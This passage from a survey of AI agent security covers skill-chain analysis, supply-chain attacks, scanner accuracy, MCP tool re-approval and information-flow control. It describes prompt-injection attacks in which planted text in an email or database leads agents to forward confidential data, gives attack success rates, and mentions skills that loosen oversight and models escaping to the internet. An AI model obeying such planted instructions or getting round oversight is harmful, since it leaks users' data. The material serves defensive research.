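| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or third parties | The agent's context or the tasks it carries out | Cleaning or isolating the content |
| Code execution | Code or commands | A command shell or the tasks the agent carries out | Explicit authorisation |
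| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, settings or other stored state | Cleaning or authorisation to write |

The search records where the data on each path came from and whether the path has reached a forbidden sink. It abandons a path that reaches an acceptable check. KnotScryer then replays each suspicious path with a harmless marker to confirm that data can travel the whole path. Finally, a language model judges whether a plausible task could link the skills in that order.

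Li and colleagues collected 13,598 skills that ClawHub, a public marketplace, had scanned and marked as clean by 18 May 2026. KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains among them. The researchers then attacked every chain in an isolated network, using three agent frameworks and three models. They planted text in the outside content that each chain's first skill reads, gave the agent a general task that used this skill, and recorded whether the agent went on to use the last skill.

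| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

On average across the nine pairings, the attacks succeeded on 79.2% of chains. Li and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they tried each chain at most twice per pairing, and more attempts might have succeeded. But a chain counted as a success if either attempt worked, so the chance that a single attempt would succeed may be below 79.2%.

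The differences between frameworks are hard to explain. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower average to its gateway, which controls some uses of skills, and its protections for certain network requests. This explanation fits the results for GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much easier to exploit in OpenClaw than in either of the other frameworks.

The four conditions seem to help filter out false alarms. When KnotScryer was run on a smaller set of skills, removing the "observable" condition raised the number of suspected chains from 13 to 126, and only 40.0% of attacks on them succeeded. Removing the "controllable" condition instead produced 103 chains, with a success rate of 33.2%. Connecting every output to every input of a compatible type would therefore produce so many false alarms that the real problems would be hard to find.

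#### How much a single-skill scanner misses

Li and colleagues say scanners that check skills one at a time can't identify these chains. They compared the 612 chains with results from a Cisco scanner that examines each skill by itself. The scanner had marked every skill as safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and at least one skill as unsafe in 522. Labels for the other 6 were missing or incomplete.

The 84 chains are good evidence that checking each skill separately is not enough. But an operator who refused every skill that Cisco's scanner flagged would have avoided 522 of the 612 chains (85%) without drawing a graph. Li and colleagues reply that such a scanner can only mark a skill as suspicious and cannot show the path from source to sink. That limitation matters more to an operator who wants to keep a useful skill and block only its dangerous combinations than to one who is willing to do without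 the skill.

#### How likely users are to have a dangerous chain

KnotScryer found only 13 chains in the smaller set, which consisted of 1,062 popular skills with at least 20 stars or 1,500 downloads each. Researchers exploited all 13 with GLM-5.1 on at least one framework.

The number is small partly because the 1,062 popular skills form only about 563,000 possible pairs, compared with about 92 million for the full collection. Popular skills produced more than three times as many chains per possible pair as the full collection. This comparison is rough because a chain can contain more than two skills and KnotScryer limits how many arrows and chains it keeps. Users also don't choose skills at random, and someone who installs a skill for reading email may well want one for sending it.

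The study's most detailed test included that combination. The user asked the agent to check their email and "handle what's needed". The inbox contained confidential contract figures and a phishing email with instructions to forward those figures using a particular skill. The agent forwarded them, but it refused when the researchers removed the skill.

The attacker in this test knew which skills the user had installed and named the one to use. A real attacker would usually have to guess which skills were installed, which is easiest for popular ones. The two skills form a lethal trifecta, because one reads private data and strangers' messages and the other sends email, so Willison's check would have found this case in a minute. KnotScryer's advantage is that it can search thousands of skills and find other kinds of harm, such as running an attacker's code.

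KnotScryer covers only data that the agent passes between skills, so it would miss data that two skills might exchange directly through a shared file or a setting on the machine. Li and colleagues also can't estimate what share of all dangerous chains they found, because nobody has a complete list.

### Attack graphs and risk scores

A data-flow graph shows where data can go, but not what an attacker needs to do first. An attack graph shows this by using the stages of an attack as its nodes. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) label each arrow between stages with the attacker's technique and any condition it requires, and mark where a defence could interrupt the attack.

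The October attack on LiteLLM suits this kind of graph because the attacker needed a credential from each step to carry out the next. A diagram of how data normally moves through LiteLLM's systems might not have shown this sequence, because attackers can use a stolen credential in ways its owner never does.

An attack graph can only show an attack that the analyst has already thought of. A data-flow search can find a leak that nobody had imagined, if the flows are on the graph. Attack graphs are also less useful when there is no attacker, as when bank details end up in traces. It makes sense to start with the data-flow graph and draw attack graphs for its most serious paths.

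Leath and Huang describe an open-source tool, TITO, that builds part of the map from an agent's code. They ran it on an assistant that could execute commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats. The most important path ran from the user's message through the model to all of these tools, with no permission check. A list of separate faults would have included four medium-severity gaps between components, but would not have shown that they formed one route through the system.

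TITO works mainly on MAESTRO's layers 1 to 3, where most of the evidence is in the code. Leath and Huang plan to extend it to infrastructure, monitoring and outside services. Until then, it may miss a container's network settings or what a monitoring vendor does with the traces it receives.

A long list of paths also raises the question of which to fix first. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a score for each path π:

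R(π) = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, and E is how easily someone can exploit it. S is the severity of the final harm, and A is how far the damage spreads along the way. K measures how well the defences work:

K = probability of catastrophe without the defences / probability with them

If K is 2, for example, the defences halve the probability of catastrophe. A defence that doesn't affect the path leaves K unchanged, so the company gets no credit for it.

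Karim and colleagues apply the score to an invented banking agent that processes loan documents. In their scenario, a corrupted document misleads the agent, a delay in review lets the error persist, and the customer's case goes wrong. With the defences in place, the probability of catastrophe is 22.3% and K is 1.339, which implies a probability of about 30% without them. The final score is 966,412, compared with 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot.

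These numbers are less precise than they look. Karim and colleagues used default values rather than measurements, and say the scores are suitable only for comparison. The calculation covers 0.75 seconds, much shorter than any real loan review. The model treats the factors in the numerator as independent, and an analyst has to identify the paths by hand. K is probably the most useful part, because a company can use it to compare two ways of cutting the same path even if it can't estimate the total risk.

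### Flows nobody drew and tools added later

A search can find only the paths in the graph, and analysts often start from a diagram of how a system should work. The graph of the expense-claims agent has no arrow from the agent program to the document store. If the agent also saves notes in the store, as in the case of the invented expenses rule, false information from one claim could affect later ones. The search would miss this path even if the analyst followed every step correctly.

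Drawing the data flows that each component's permissions allow is safer than drawing the ones its developers intended. If the agent's account can write to the document store, the graph should have an arrow from the agent to the store, even if no one expects the agent to write there. An analyst can also compare the graph with network logs and access records. Even then, the graph will lack any path through an unknown software flaw, like the path OpenAI's models used to reach the internet in July 2026.

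Some threats involve only data flows that the company allows. In another threat from OWASP's expense case, the company updates its travel policy but not the searchable copy in the document store, so the agent keeps applying the old rules. A search for single paths would also miss the leak described earlier, in which traces contain staff numbers and a directory links them to names.

A correct map also goes out of date. Leath and Huang consider this the main problem with threat models for agents, because developers keep adding tools, changing the model's instructions and connecting new kinds of memory. Each new tool can connect to everything the model reads. For instance, if the expense-claims agent gained a web tool for finding hotels, text from the web could reach the payment system by a new route, and bank details could leak in a search query.

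TITO can scan every proposed code change and report only the threats that the change would introduce. Developers see these threats before the tool goes into use, and the company can block a change that creates a critical one. This works for tools that developers add through code. But if a running agent installs a skill or connects to a new MCP server, the code may not change, so nothing would trigger the scan. The company would need to run the scan during installation and prevent the agent from using the new tool until the scan finished.

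## Checking components with inventories, scanners and signatures

A data-flow map shows what each component can reach, but the operator also needs to know which components are present and whether anyone has tampered with them. Several kinds of check help, though each has a narrow scope.

| Check | Question it answers | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Which components does the system contain? | Whether any of them is harmful |
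| Scanner | Does this component look harmful? | Harm of a kind the scanner doesn't look for |
| Signature | Who published this file, and has it changed since? | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the account |
| Provenance attestation | Which pipeline built this package, and from what source? | Whether an attacker was inside the pipeline |
| Hash pin | Is this the exact file that someone approved? | Whether they were right to approve it |

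A component can pass all five checks and still be unsafe in a particular system. Suppose the expense-claims agent uses a tracing library that sends complete traces to the monitoring vendor. The library is on the list, contains no malware, and comes from its real publisher through its real pipeline. It would do no harm in an agent that answers questions about train times, but in the expense-claims agent it sends employees' bank details to an outside company.

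### What a bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The idea comes from manufacturing. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names three main standards: SPDX from the Linux Foundation, CycloneDX from OWASP, and SWID tags, which the US standards institute NIST maintains. SPDX became an international standard in 2021. CycloneDX 1.6 became the standard ECMA-424 in June 2024, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

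Such a list is most useful after an incident. When news of the first LiteLLM compromise broke in March, a company with an up-to-date list could search it for version 1.82.7, including copies that other libraries had brought in. A company can also check its list against the public register of vulnerabilities, but this finds only registered flaws, which excludes those in the deprecated MCP servers.

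An ordinary bill of materials might list the library that loads a model without describing the model. An AI bill of materials adds the model's architecture, its training process and settings, and the datasets used to train it. A company that uses a hosted model may have to leave much of this blank, because many providers don't publish their training data.

An agent's list should also include the text that directs it, such as prompts, instruction files, skills and tool definitions. For the expense-claims agent, that means the system prompt, the travel policy and the descriptions of the payment and email tools. Editing any of these can change what the agent does, even if every software package stays the same.

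Skills have a related document called a skill card. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA regards a skill as trustworthy only after it has been scanned, reviewed, signed and documented in such a card. When the paper was written, the ClawHub marketplace already produced cards, but signing was still a proposal.

An inventory made when a company builds its agent's container can be complete at that point, but it won't include skills the agent later installs or MCP servers it later starts with npx. For a remote server, the company can record a name and an address, but it never sees the code. It would be better for the software that loads each component to record it, along with the time and a hash of the content. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) links an AI bill of materials to execution and to VEX, a format for stating whether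 a known flaw affects a particular product. This comes closer to showing whether a component is safe in a particular system, but it covers only known flaws.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. TanStack's own account, written by Tanner Linsley and reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, describes a chain of three faults in the project's use of GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines:

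1. The attacker proposed a code change from a copy of the project. An automated check that measured package sizes ran the proposed code in the main project's security context, without waiting for anyone to approve it.
2. That code put malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different workflows reuse. Two minutes after the files were in place, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it. The files stayed in the cache.
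3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's code, which took a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded packages straight to npm.

Linsley writes that the attack needed all three faults because each one crossed a trust boundary that the others assumed was safe. The developer who wrote the size check had tried to contain outside code by giving it read-only permissions, but the cache accepted writes through a separate credential that those permissions didn't restrict.

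The malicious packages stole cloud, GitHub and server credentials, then republished other packages the victim maintained. According to SLSA, a project that sets standards for software builds, the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

### What the attestations established

npm can attach a provenance attestation to a package, a signed statement of how and from what source a pipeline built it. The attacker had used the pipeline's real token, so all the malicious packages carried cryptographically valid attestations, which named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described them as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3.

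SLSA replied that they did not. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another. One build must not be able to poison a cache that another uses, access the platform's secrets, or influence the environment of a later build, all of which the TanStack attacker did.

This reply is correct, but its claim that a Level 3 platform would have stopped the cache poisoning is true by definition, because a platform that allows cache poisoning is not at Level 3. Someone installing a package still has to find out which level the platform that built it meets, and a valid signature doesn't show that. SLSA also acknowledges that reaching Level 3 on GitHub currently means trusting whoever controls a shared workflow instead of each developer.

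The main failure was therefore in the implementation. GitHub let a workflow that handled strangers' code write to a cache that the release workflow trusted, and TanStack ran strangers' code in such a workflow. GitHub (2026) announced on 18 June that the standard tool for fetching a project's code would, by default, refuse to fetch strangers' code in such workflows. From 26 June, low-trust workflows could read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

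People also misread the attestations, treating a valid one as evidence that a package was safe. The check worked roughly as designed by identifying the pipeline. SLSA calls the attestations accurate, and the details in them were correct. But a reader would naturally infer that the package's contents came from the named source code, and the attacker's file did not. At Level 2, that inference is unsafe whenever an attacker can run code during the build.

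Level 2 provenance is still useful against impostors. A developer who accepted only packages built from Postmark's own repository would have rejected postmark-mcp, the copy that forwarded users' emails. A similar policy wouldn't have prevented the TanStack compromise, because the attacker used the expected pipeline.

Two other measures could have caught the attack. The first is an alert for packages published during a failed release run. The attacker's code broke the project's tests, so GitHub recorded both release runs as failed, and such an alert would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The second measure is for an independent party to rebuild the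 package from its source and compare the result with the published version.

Neither a rebuild nor Level 3 protects against malicious code in the source. In the second LiteLLM compromise (October 2026), the attacker controlled the project's repositories and could start and approve a release, so even a perfectly isolated platform might have built the malicious version.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

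Researchers usually report a scanner's detection rate, which is the share of malicious components it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless components it flags. Both are needed to judge a scanner, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources into a collection of 9,740 skills. Its results below are for 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from three sources kept apart for testing.

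| Study | Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | YARA rules | 91% | 82% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
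| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | A text classifier they trained | 96% | 62% |

Cisco's scanner detected 91% of malicious skills in one study and 2.5% in the other, but the studies used different samples and settings. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised any alert. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts rated high or critical, and scanned only each skill's main instruction text, not its accompanying scripts. A detection rate therefore means little unless the study also explains what content was scanned and which alerts counted.

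The high false-alarm rate also weakens a result from the KnotScryer study, in which a Cisco scanner flagged at least one skill in 85% of the dangerous chains. If the scanner flagged each harmless skill independently with a probability of 55%, it would flag at least one skill in 1 − 0.45² = 80% of harmless pairs. Much of the 85% could therefore be due to chance, although the two studies may have used different scanner settings.

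#### Why the best systems still raise many false alarms

Truong-Le and colleagues' own system performed best because it also ran each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the skill can do little damage. An agent tried the skill's safe functions, refused dangerous steps and recorded what the skill had requested. A language model then assessed this evidence along with the results of ordinary scanning rules.

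Given only the skill's content, the model detected 68% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. With the sandbox evidence, it detected 79% and wrongly flagged five. Adding the rules raised detection to 85% without adding false alarms. Each skill ran in the sandbox for up to five minutes, and the analysis that followed used eight high-end graphics processors, so this approach takes far more time and computing power than matching patterns. It could also miss a skill that acts maliciously only under conditions the sandbox doesn't reproduce.

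Even an 8% false-alarm rate is a problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 100 skills in a marketplace of 10,000 are malicious. At the measured rates, this system would flag 85 of them along with about 825 harmless skills, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cisco's scanner with a language model would also catch 85, but it would raise about 6,600 false alarms.

Results on *SkillTrustBench*, a set of 5,520 test cases, are more encouraging. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that a scanner with the strongest language models scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. But the same researchers released both the scanner and the benchmark. Scores can also fall sharply on unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues' text classifier averaged an F1 of 0.93 across the malicious and harmless classes when they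 split their collection at random into training and test sets, but 0.67 when the test skills came from sources absent from its training data. In the second test, it still caught nearly all the malicious skills but flagged most of the harmless ones as malicious.

### Disagreement between scanners

A marketplace might try to compensate for weak scanners by using several. Koc and colleagues compared three on 67,453 skills in ClawHub. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus products, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests.

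Of the skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 0.69% were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair of scanners.

Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, not because they are defective. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the marketplace had judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the skills judged only suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. This pattern fits their explanation, but the judgements came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they are not an independent standard.

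Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two security specialists judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The specialists marked any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malware. Weighted to the 276 skills from which the sample came, the results were:

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that were correct |
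|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

The specialists would have marked 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Because all three scanners together still missed many concerns, specialisation can't be the whole explanation. The 276 skills were those whose archived files exactly matched the current version, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

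An operator who rejected every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would lose more than half of ClawHub, including many skills whose powers are legitimate for their purpose. Rejecting only the skills that all three flagged would catch very little.

Some of the errors come from what developers ask a scanner to look for. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines instructions that loosen or tighten human oversight of an agent. Depending on the scanner, 13% to 29% of flags fell on instructions that tighten oversight, so the scanners had treated safeguards as risks. The best scanner reached an F1 of 0.36 at finding instructions that loosen oversight. When the researchers asked the same language model the scanners use about oversight directly, instead of whether a skill was malicious, the F1 rose to 0.65. The comparison favours the direct question because it matches what the test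 measured, but the score improved without a better model.

### Scanners for MCP servers

There is less evidence on MCP servers, and it is no more reassuring. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the scanner mcp-scan on 120 specially built malicious servers. The scanner detected four, all of which had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested the version of Cisco's MCP scanner that doesn't use a language model on servers that the researchers had tampered with. It had a detection rate of 15.9% and a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, so it was about as likely to flag a safe server as a compromised one. The scanner reads only the list of tools that a server offers, so it can't detect an attack that changes the code and leaves the list alone. The same limitation causes false alarms in the version with a language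 model, which, according to *VIPER-MCP*, judges tools by their descriptions and labels some legitimate but powerful ones unsafe.

A code scanner's accuracy depends on the type of fault. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) manually checked 294 findings from its own scanner and confirmed 56%. For faults visible in a single line, such as a dependency without a fixed version, 79% to 93% of findings were correct, compared with only 17% to 24% for faults that depend on where data goes, such as whether a piece of text reaches a command shell. A scanner that only matches patterns doesn't follow data from source to sink.

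### Pinning and the cost of delay

Pinning a component to a hash makes the installer accept only the file that someone has already approved and reject any new version, whether or not it looks harmful. But pinned components go stale, as CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* points out, so someone has to keep updating the pins.

GitHub's Dependabot tool can propose these updates. It now has a cooldown like the one PyPI suggests. According to GitHub, it waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing an ordinary update, but proposes security updates immediately.

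A three-day wait before installing new releases would have been more than long enough to avoid the TanStack attack. Outside researchers who monitor new packages found that attack, and they don't need ordinary users to install a package first, so they could still catch a malicious release in time if everyone waited. Waiting offers less protection against a quiet change like the one in postmark-mcp, which might go unnoticed for longer than three days.

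### Re-approval when a tool changes

Users approve an agent's tool based on its name, description and input schema, but the server's owner can change any of these later. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that they haven't changed, and that clients don't alert users when they do.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners in *SchemaCaps*. They found none that asks the user again when a tool's schema starts to accept more than before, although they could not determine how two of the eight behave. One product has an optional check that flags any change.

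Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets agents run commands, added an input that lets the agent choose the command shell. Every old request still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. But a company may have assumed one particular shell when it wrote its rules about which commands the agent may run.

Asking the user about every change would catch this, but Ameur and colleagues show how many questions it would produce. They examined 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, covering 565 updates between consecutive releases, and counted how often each rule would require approval of an existing tool.

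| When the user must approve again | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The schema allows something new | 645 |
| Some old requests stop working | 617 |

For third-party servers, requiring approval for every change would mean users face about eight questions per update, and many would probably stop reading them. Under the last rule, users would get the fewest questions, but about the wrong changes. It would have accepted, without asking the user, 412 tool updates that widened what the agent could do. In at least 76 of these, the new or wider input affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

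The third rule is Ameur and colleagues' own proposal. Let K be the inputs that could carry authority, which by default means all of them. Let π_K[S] be the combinations of values for those inputs that the old schema S allows, and π_K[S′] the combinations under the new one. The update goes through without a question only if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

that is, only if the new schema allows nothing that the old one didn't. A tool may become stricter without anyone's approval but may not gain new options. When software can't decide whether the condition holds, it asks the user. This rule ignores changes to descriptions, so an attacker could still add malicious instructions there, and a company that worries about this would have to accept the larger number of questions or scan the new text.

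*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that re-auditing only the servers that had changed frequently left too many later changes unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and periodically reviewing the whole registry.

None of these rules helps if a server's behavior changes while its definition stays the same, as happened when postmark-mcp began to copy emails. Pinning a package's hash guards against this when the package is on the user's own machine, but the operator can observe only what a remote server receives and returns.

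## Tracking data while the agent runs

A company can use inventories, scanners and signatures to check an agent's components, mostly before the agent uses them. It can also track data during each run with information-flow control. Software labels every piece of data, updates the labels as the agent copies and combines the data, and checks them before the agent sends anything or acts. The basic theory of information-flow control is decades older than AI agents.

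Access permissions alone can't keep bank details out of the expense-claims agent's traces. Denning pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access controls govern who may open a file but not where its contents can go next.

### Denning's lattice

Denning assigns every piece of data to a security class. A flow relation, written →, states which classes of data may move into which others. A combining operation, written ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several pieces of data. If a program computes a value from a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

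class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

Data combined from several sources gets the least strict class that is at least as strict as the class of every source. Denning shows that classes ordered this way form a mathematical structure called a lattice. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a summary that draws on the first two may go only to places cleared for both.

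If each step of a program obeys the rule, so does any sequence of steps. Labels extend this assurance across layers because they travel with the data, which separate reviews of each layer can't do. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the system computes the log entry from the secret, so the entry inherits the secret's class. The rule keeps the entry out of a public log, even though it reveals nothing by itself.

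Agents need a second label, for trustworthiness, because outsiders can influence what they do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses a secrecy label that lists who may read the data and a trust label that is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When an agent combines data from several sources, only people allowed to read every source may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any source is.

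### The expense-claims agent with labels

Suppose each secrecy label lists which of these outside parties may receive the data: the employee (E), the model provider (M), the payment system (P) and the monitoring vendor (V). Data is also marked as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The company has two rules. Data may go only to the parties on its secrecy label, and a person must approve any payment request based on untrusted data.

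In the simplest design, the agent keeps everything it reads in one record, which has a single combined label.

| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the instructions and travel policy | T; E, M, P, V | T; E, M, P, V | Allowed |
| 2. Read the employee's email and receipt | U; E, M, P, V | U; E, M, P, V | Allowed |
| 3. Send the record to the model | None | U; E, M, P, V | Allowed, since M is on the list |
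| 4. Fetch the employee's bank details | T; P | U; P | Allowed |
| 5. Send a trace to the monitoring vendor | None | U; P | Refused, since V is not on the list |
| 6. Ask the model to prepare the payment | None | U; P | Refused, since M is not on the list |

The company wants the refusal in step 5, because the trace would have leaked the bank details. But the refusal in step 6 ends the task. One confidential item has restricted everything in the record, including a harmless hotel receipt.

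The usual remedy is for the agent to store the bank details in a variable and write only the variable's name, such as #bank_details, in the record. The run then continues from step 4.

| Step | Labels that matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Store the bank details in a variable | Variable: T; P. Record: U; E, M, P, V | Allowed |
| 5. Send a trace containing the variable's name | Record: U; E, M, P, V | Allowed |
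| 6. Ask the model to prepare the payment | Record: U; E, M, P, V | Allowed |
| 7. Pay $180 to #bank_details | Request: U; E, M, P, V. Variable: T; P | Waits for a person, since the request is untrusted |
| 8. Email the employee | Record: U; E, M, P, V | Allowed |

Software outside the model replaces the name with the real account number only when calling the payment system, so neither the model provider nor the vendor receives the number.

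All of this depends on the initial labels being right. If the employee types an account number into the email, the email's label still allows it to go to the vendor. Costa and colleagues have a similar problem because they infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce the rules

Two systems from 2025 apply these ideas to agents. Both build on Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second, isolated model reads untrusted text.

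*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planning model in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a Python program before it reads any outside data. A special interpreter runs the program, records which data each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. A malicious email may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

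Microsoft's FIDES plans while it runs. Software around the model labels each message and tool result, and stores a result in a variable if adding it to the conversation history would make the history's label stricter. The software checks the rules before each tool call. If the planning model needs a variable's contents, it can either open the variable, which makes the label stricter, or query the isolated model about it.

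FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company might let such an answer influence important actions, since a single bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. That would be a mistake for expense claims, because an attacker with a forged receipt only needs to change the answer to "Does this receipt comply with the policy?"

Both systems originally reduced the number of tasks an agent could complete. Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. Without attacks, an unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed about 82% of the tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. The same agent with label checks completed 41%, and FIDES completed 52%. In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES.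 When the researchers turned off the checks but kept the variables, 21 succeeded, so hiding untrusted data was not enough on its own.

### Results from 2026

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair to label tracking, because that agent never asks for approval, while many real products ask a person to approve every important action. Label checks can make most of those requests unnecessary.

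They built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every important action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
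| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks with no human help as the unlabelled agent did with unlimited approvals. However, it needs more computation, and with GPT-4o it cost roughly four to ten times as much as an agent with simple label checks. Kolluri and colleagues estimated prices only for GPT-4o and had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

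CaMeL's stricter design still reduces the share of tasks that agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing what that output looks like.

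*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes another restriction by letting the isolated model use tools even after it reads untrusted text, because its labels limit which calls can succeed. In one example, data from "phony.com" lowers the trust label, so writing to a destination reserved for the user's own data causes an error.

### Labels lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents that are each secure under CaMeL can be insecure together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent obtained details of job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the details to an outside address.

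The first two agents treated the database content as untrusted. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the attacker's instruction and sent the email. The test did not use CaMeL's optional rules about who may receive data, but they might well have failed too, because the summary arrived without its labels.

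Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a team of agents has a tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask the agents to pass results on, some request will let that data change an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data with its labels. In tests with 949 attacks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel reduced the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

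Labels may still be needed, even though GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may do better, and *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

### Labels that spread too far

Combining data can only make a label stricter, so after a long task an agent may have permission to do very little. Storing data in variables delays this, but it doesn't help when the agent has to read untrusted text to decide what to do next. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

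One remedy is to let the user endorse a piece of data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, PRUDENTIA can do all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious item in the list approves it with the rest.

Another remedy is to work out which parts of the record influenced the model's answer and use only their labels. This permits more, but the company depends on an estimate of influence that may be wrong.

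### Information that moves without copying

Paraphrasing doesn't defeat label tracking. FIDES labels the model's output according to everything the model read, regardless of how the output is worded. Information that an agent reveals through its choices is a harder problem.

A program can reveal a value without copying it, which Denning calls an implicit flow. Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 if a is 0. Anyone who later sees that b is still 1 knows that a is not 0. An agent might likewise read an employee's bank details and then send one of two standard letters. Both letters are public text, but the choice between them may reveal something about the account.

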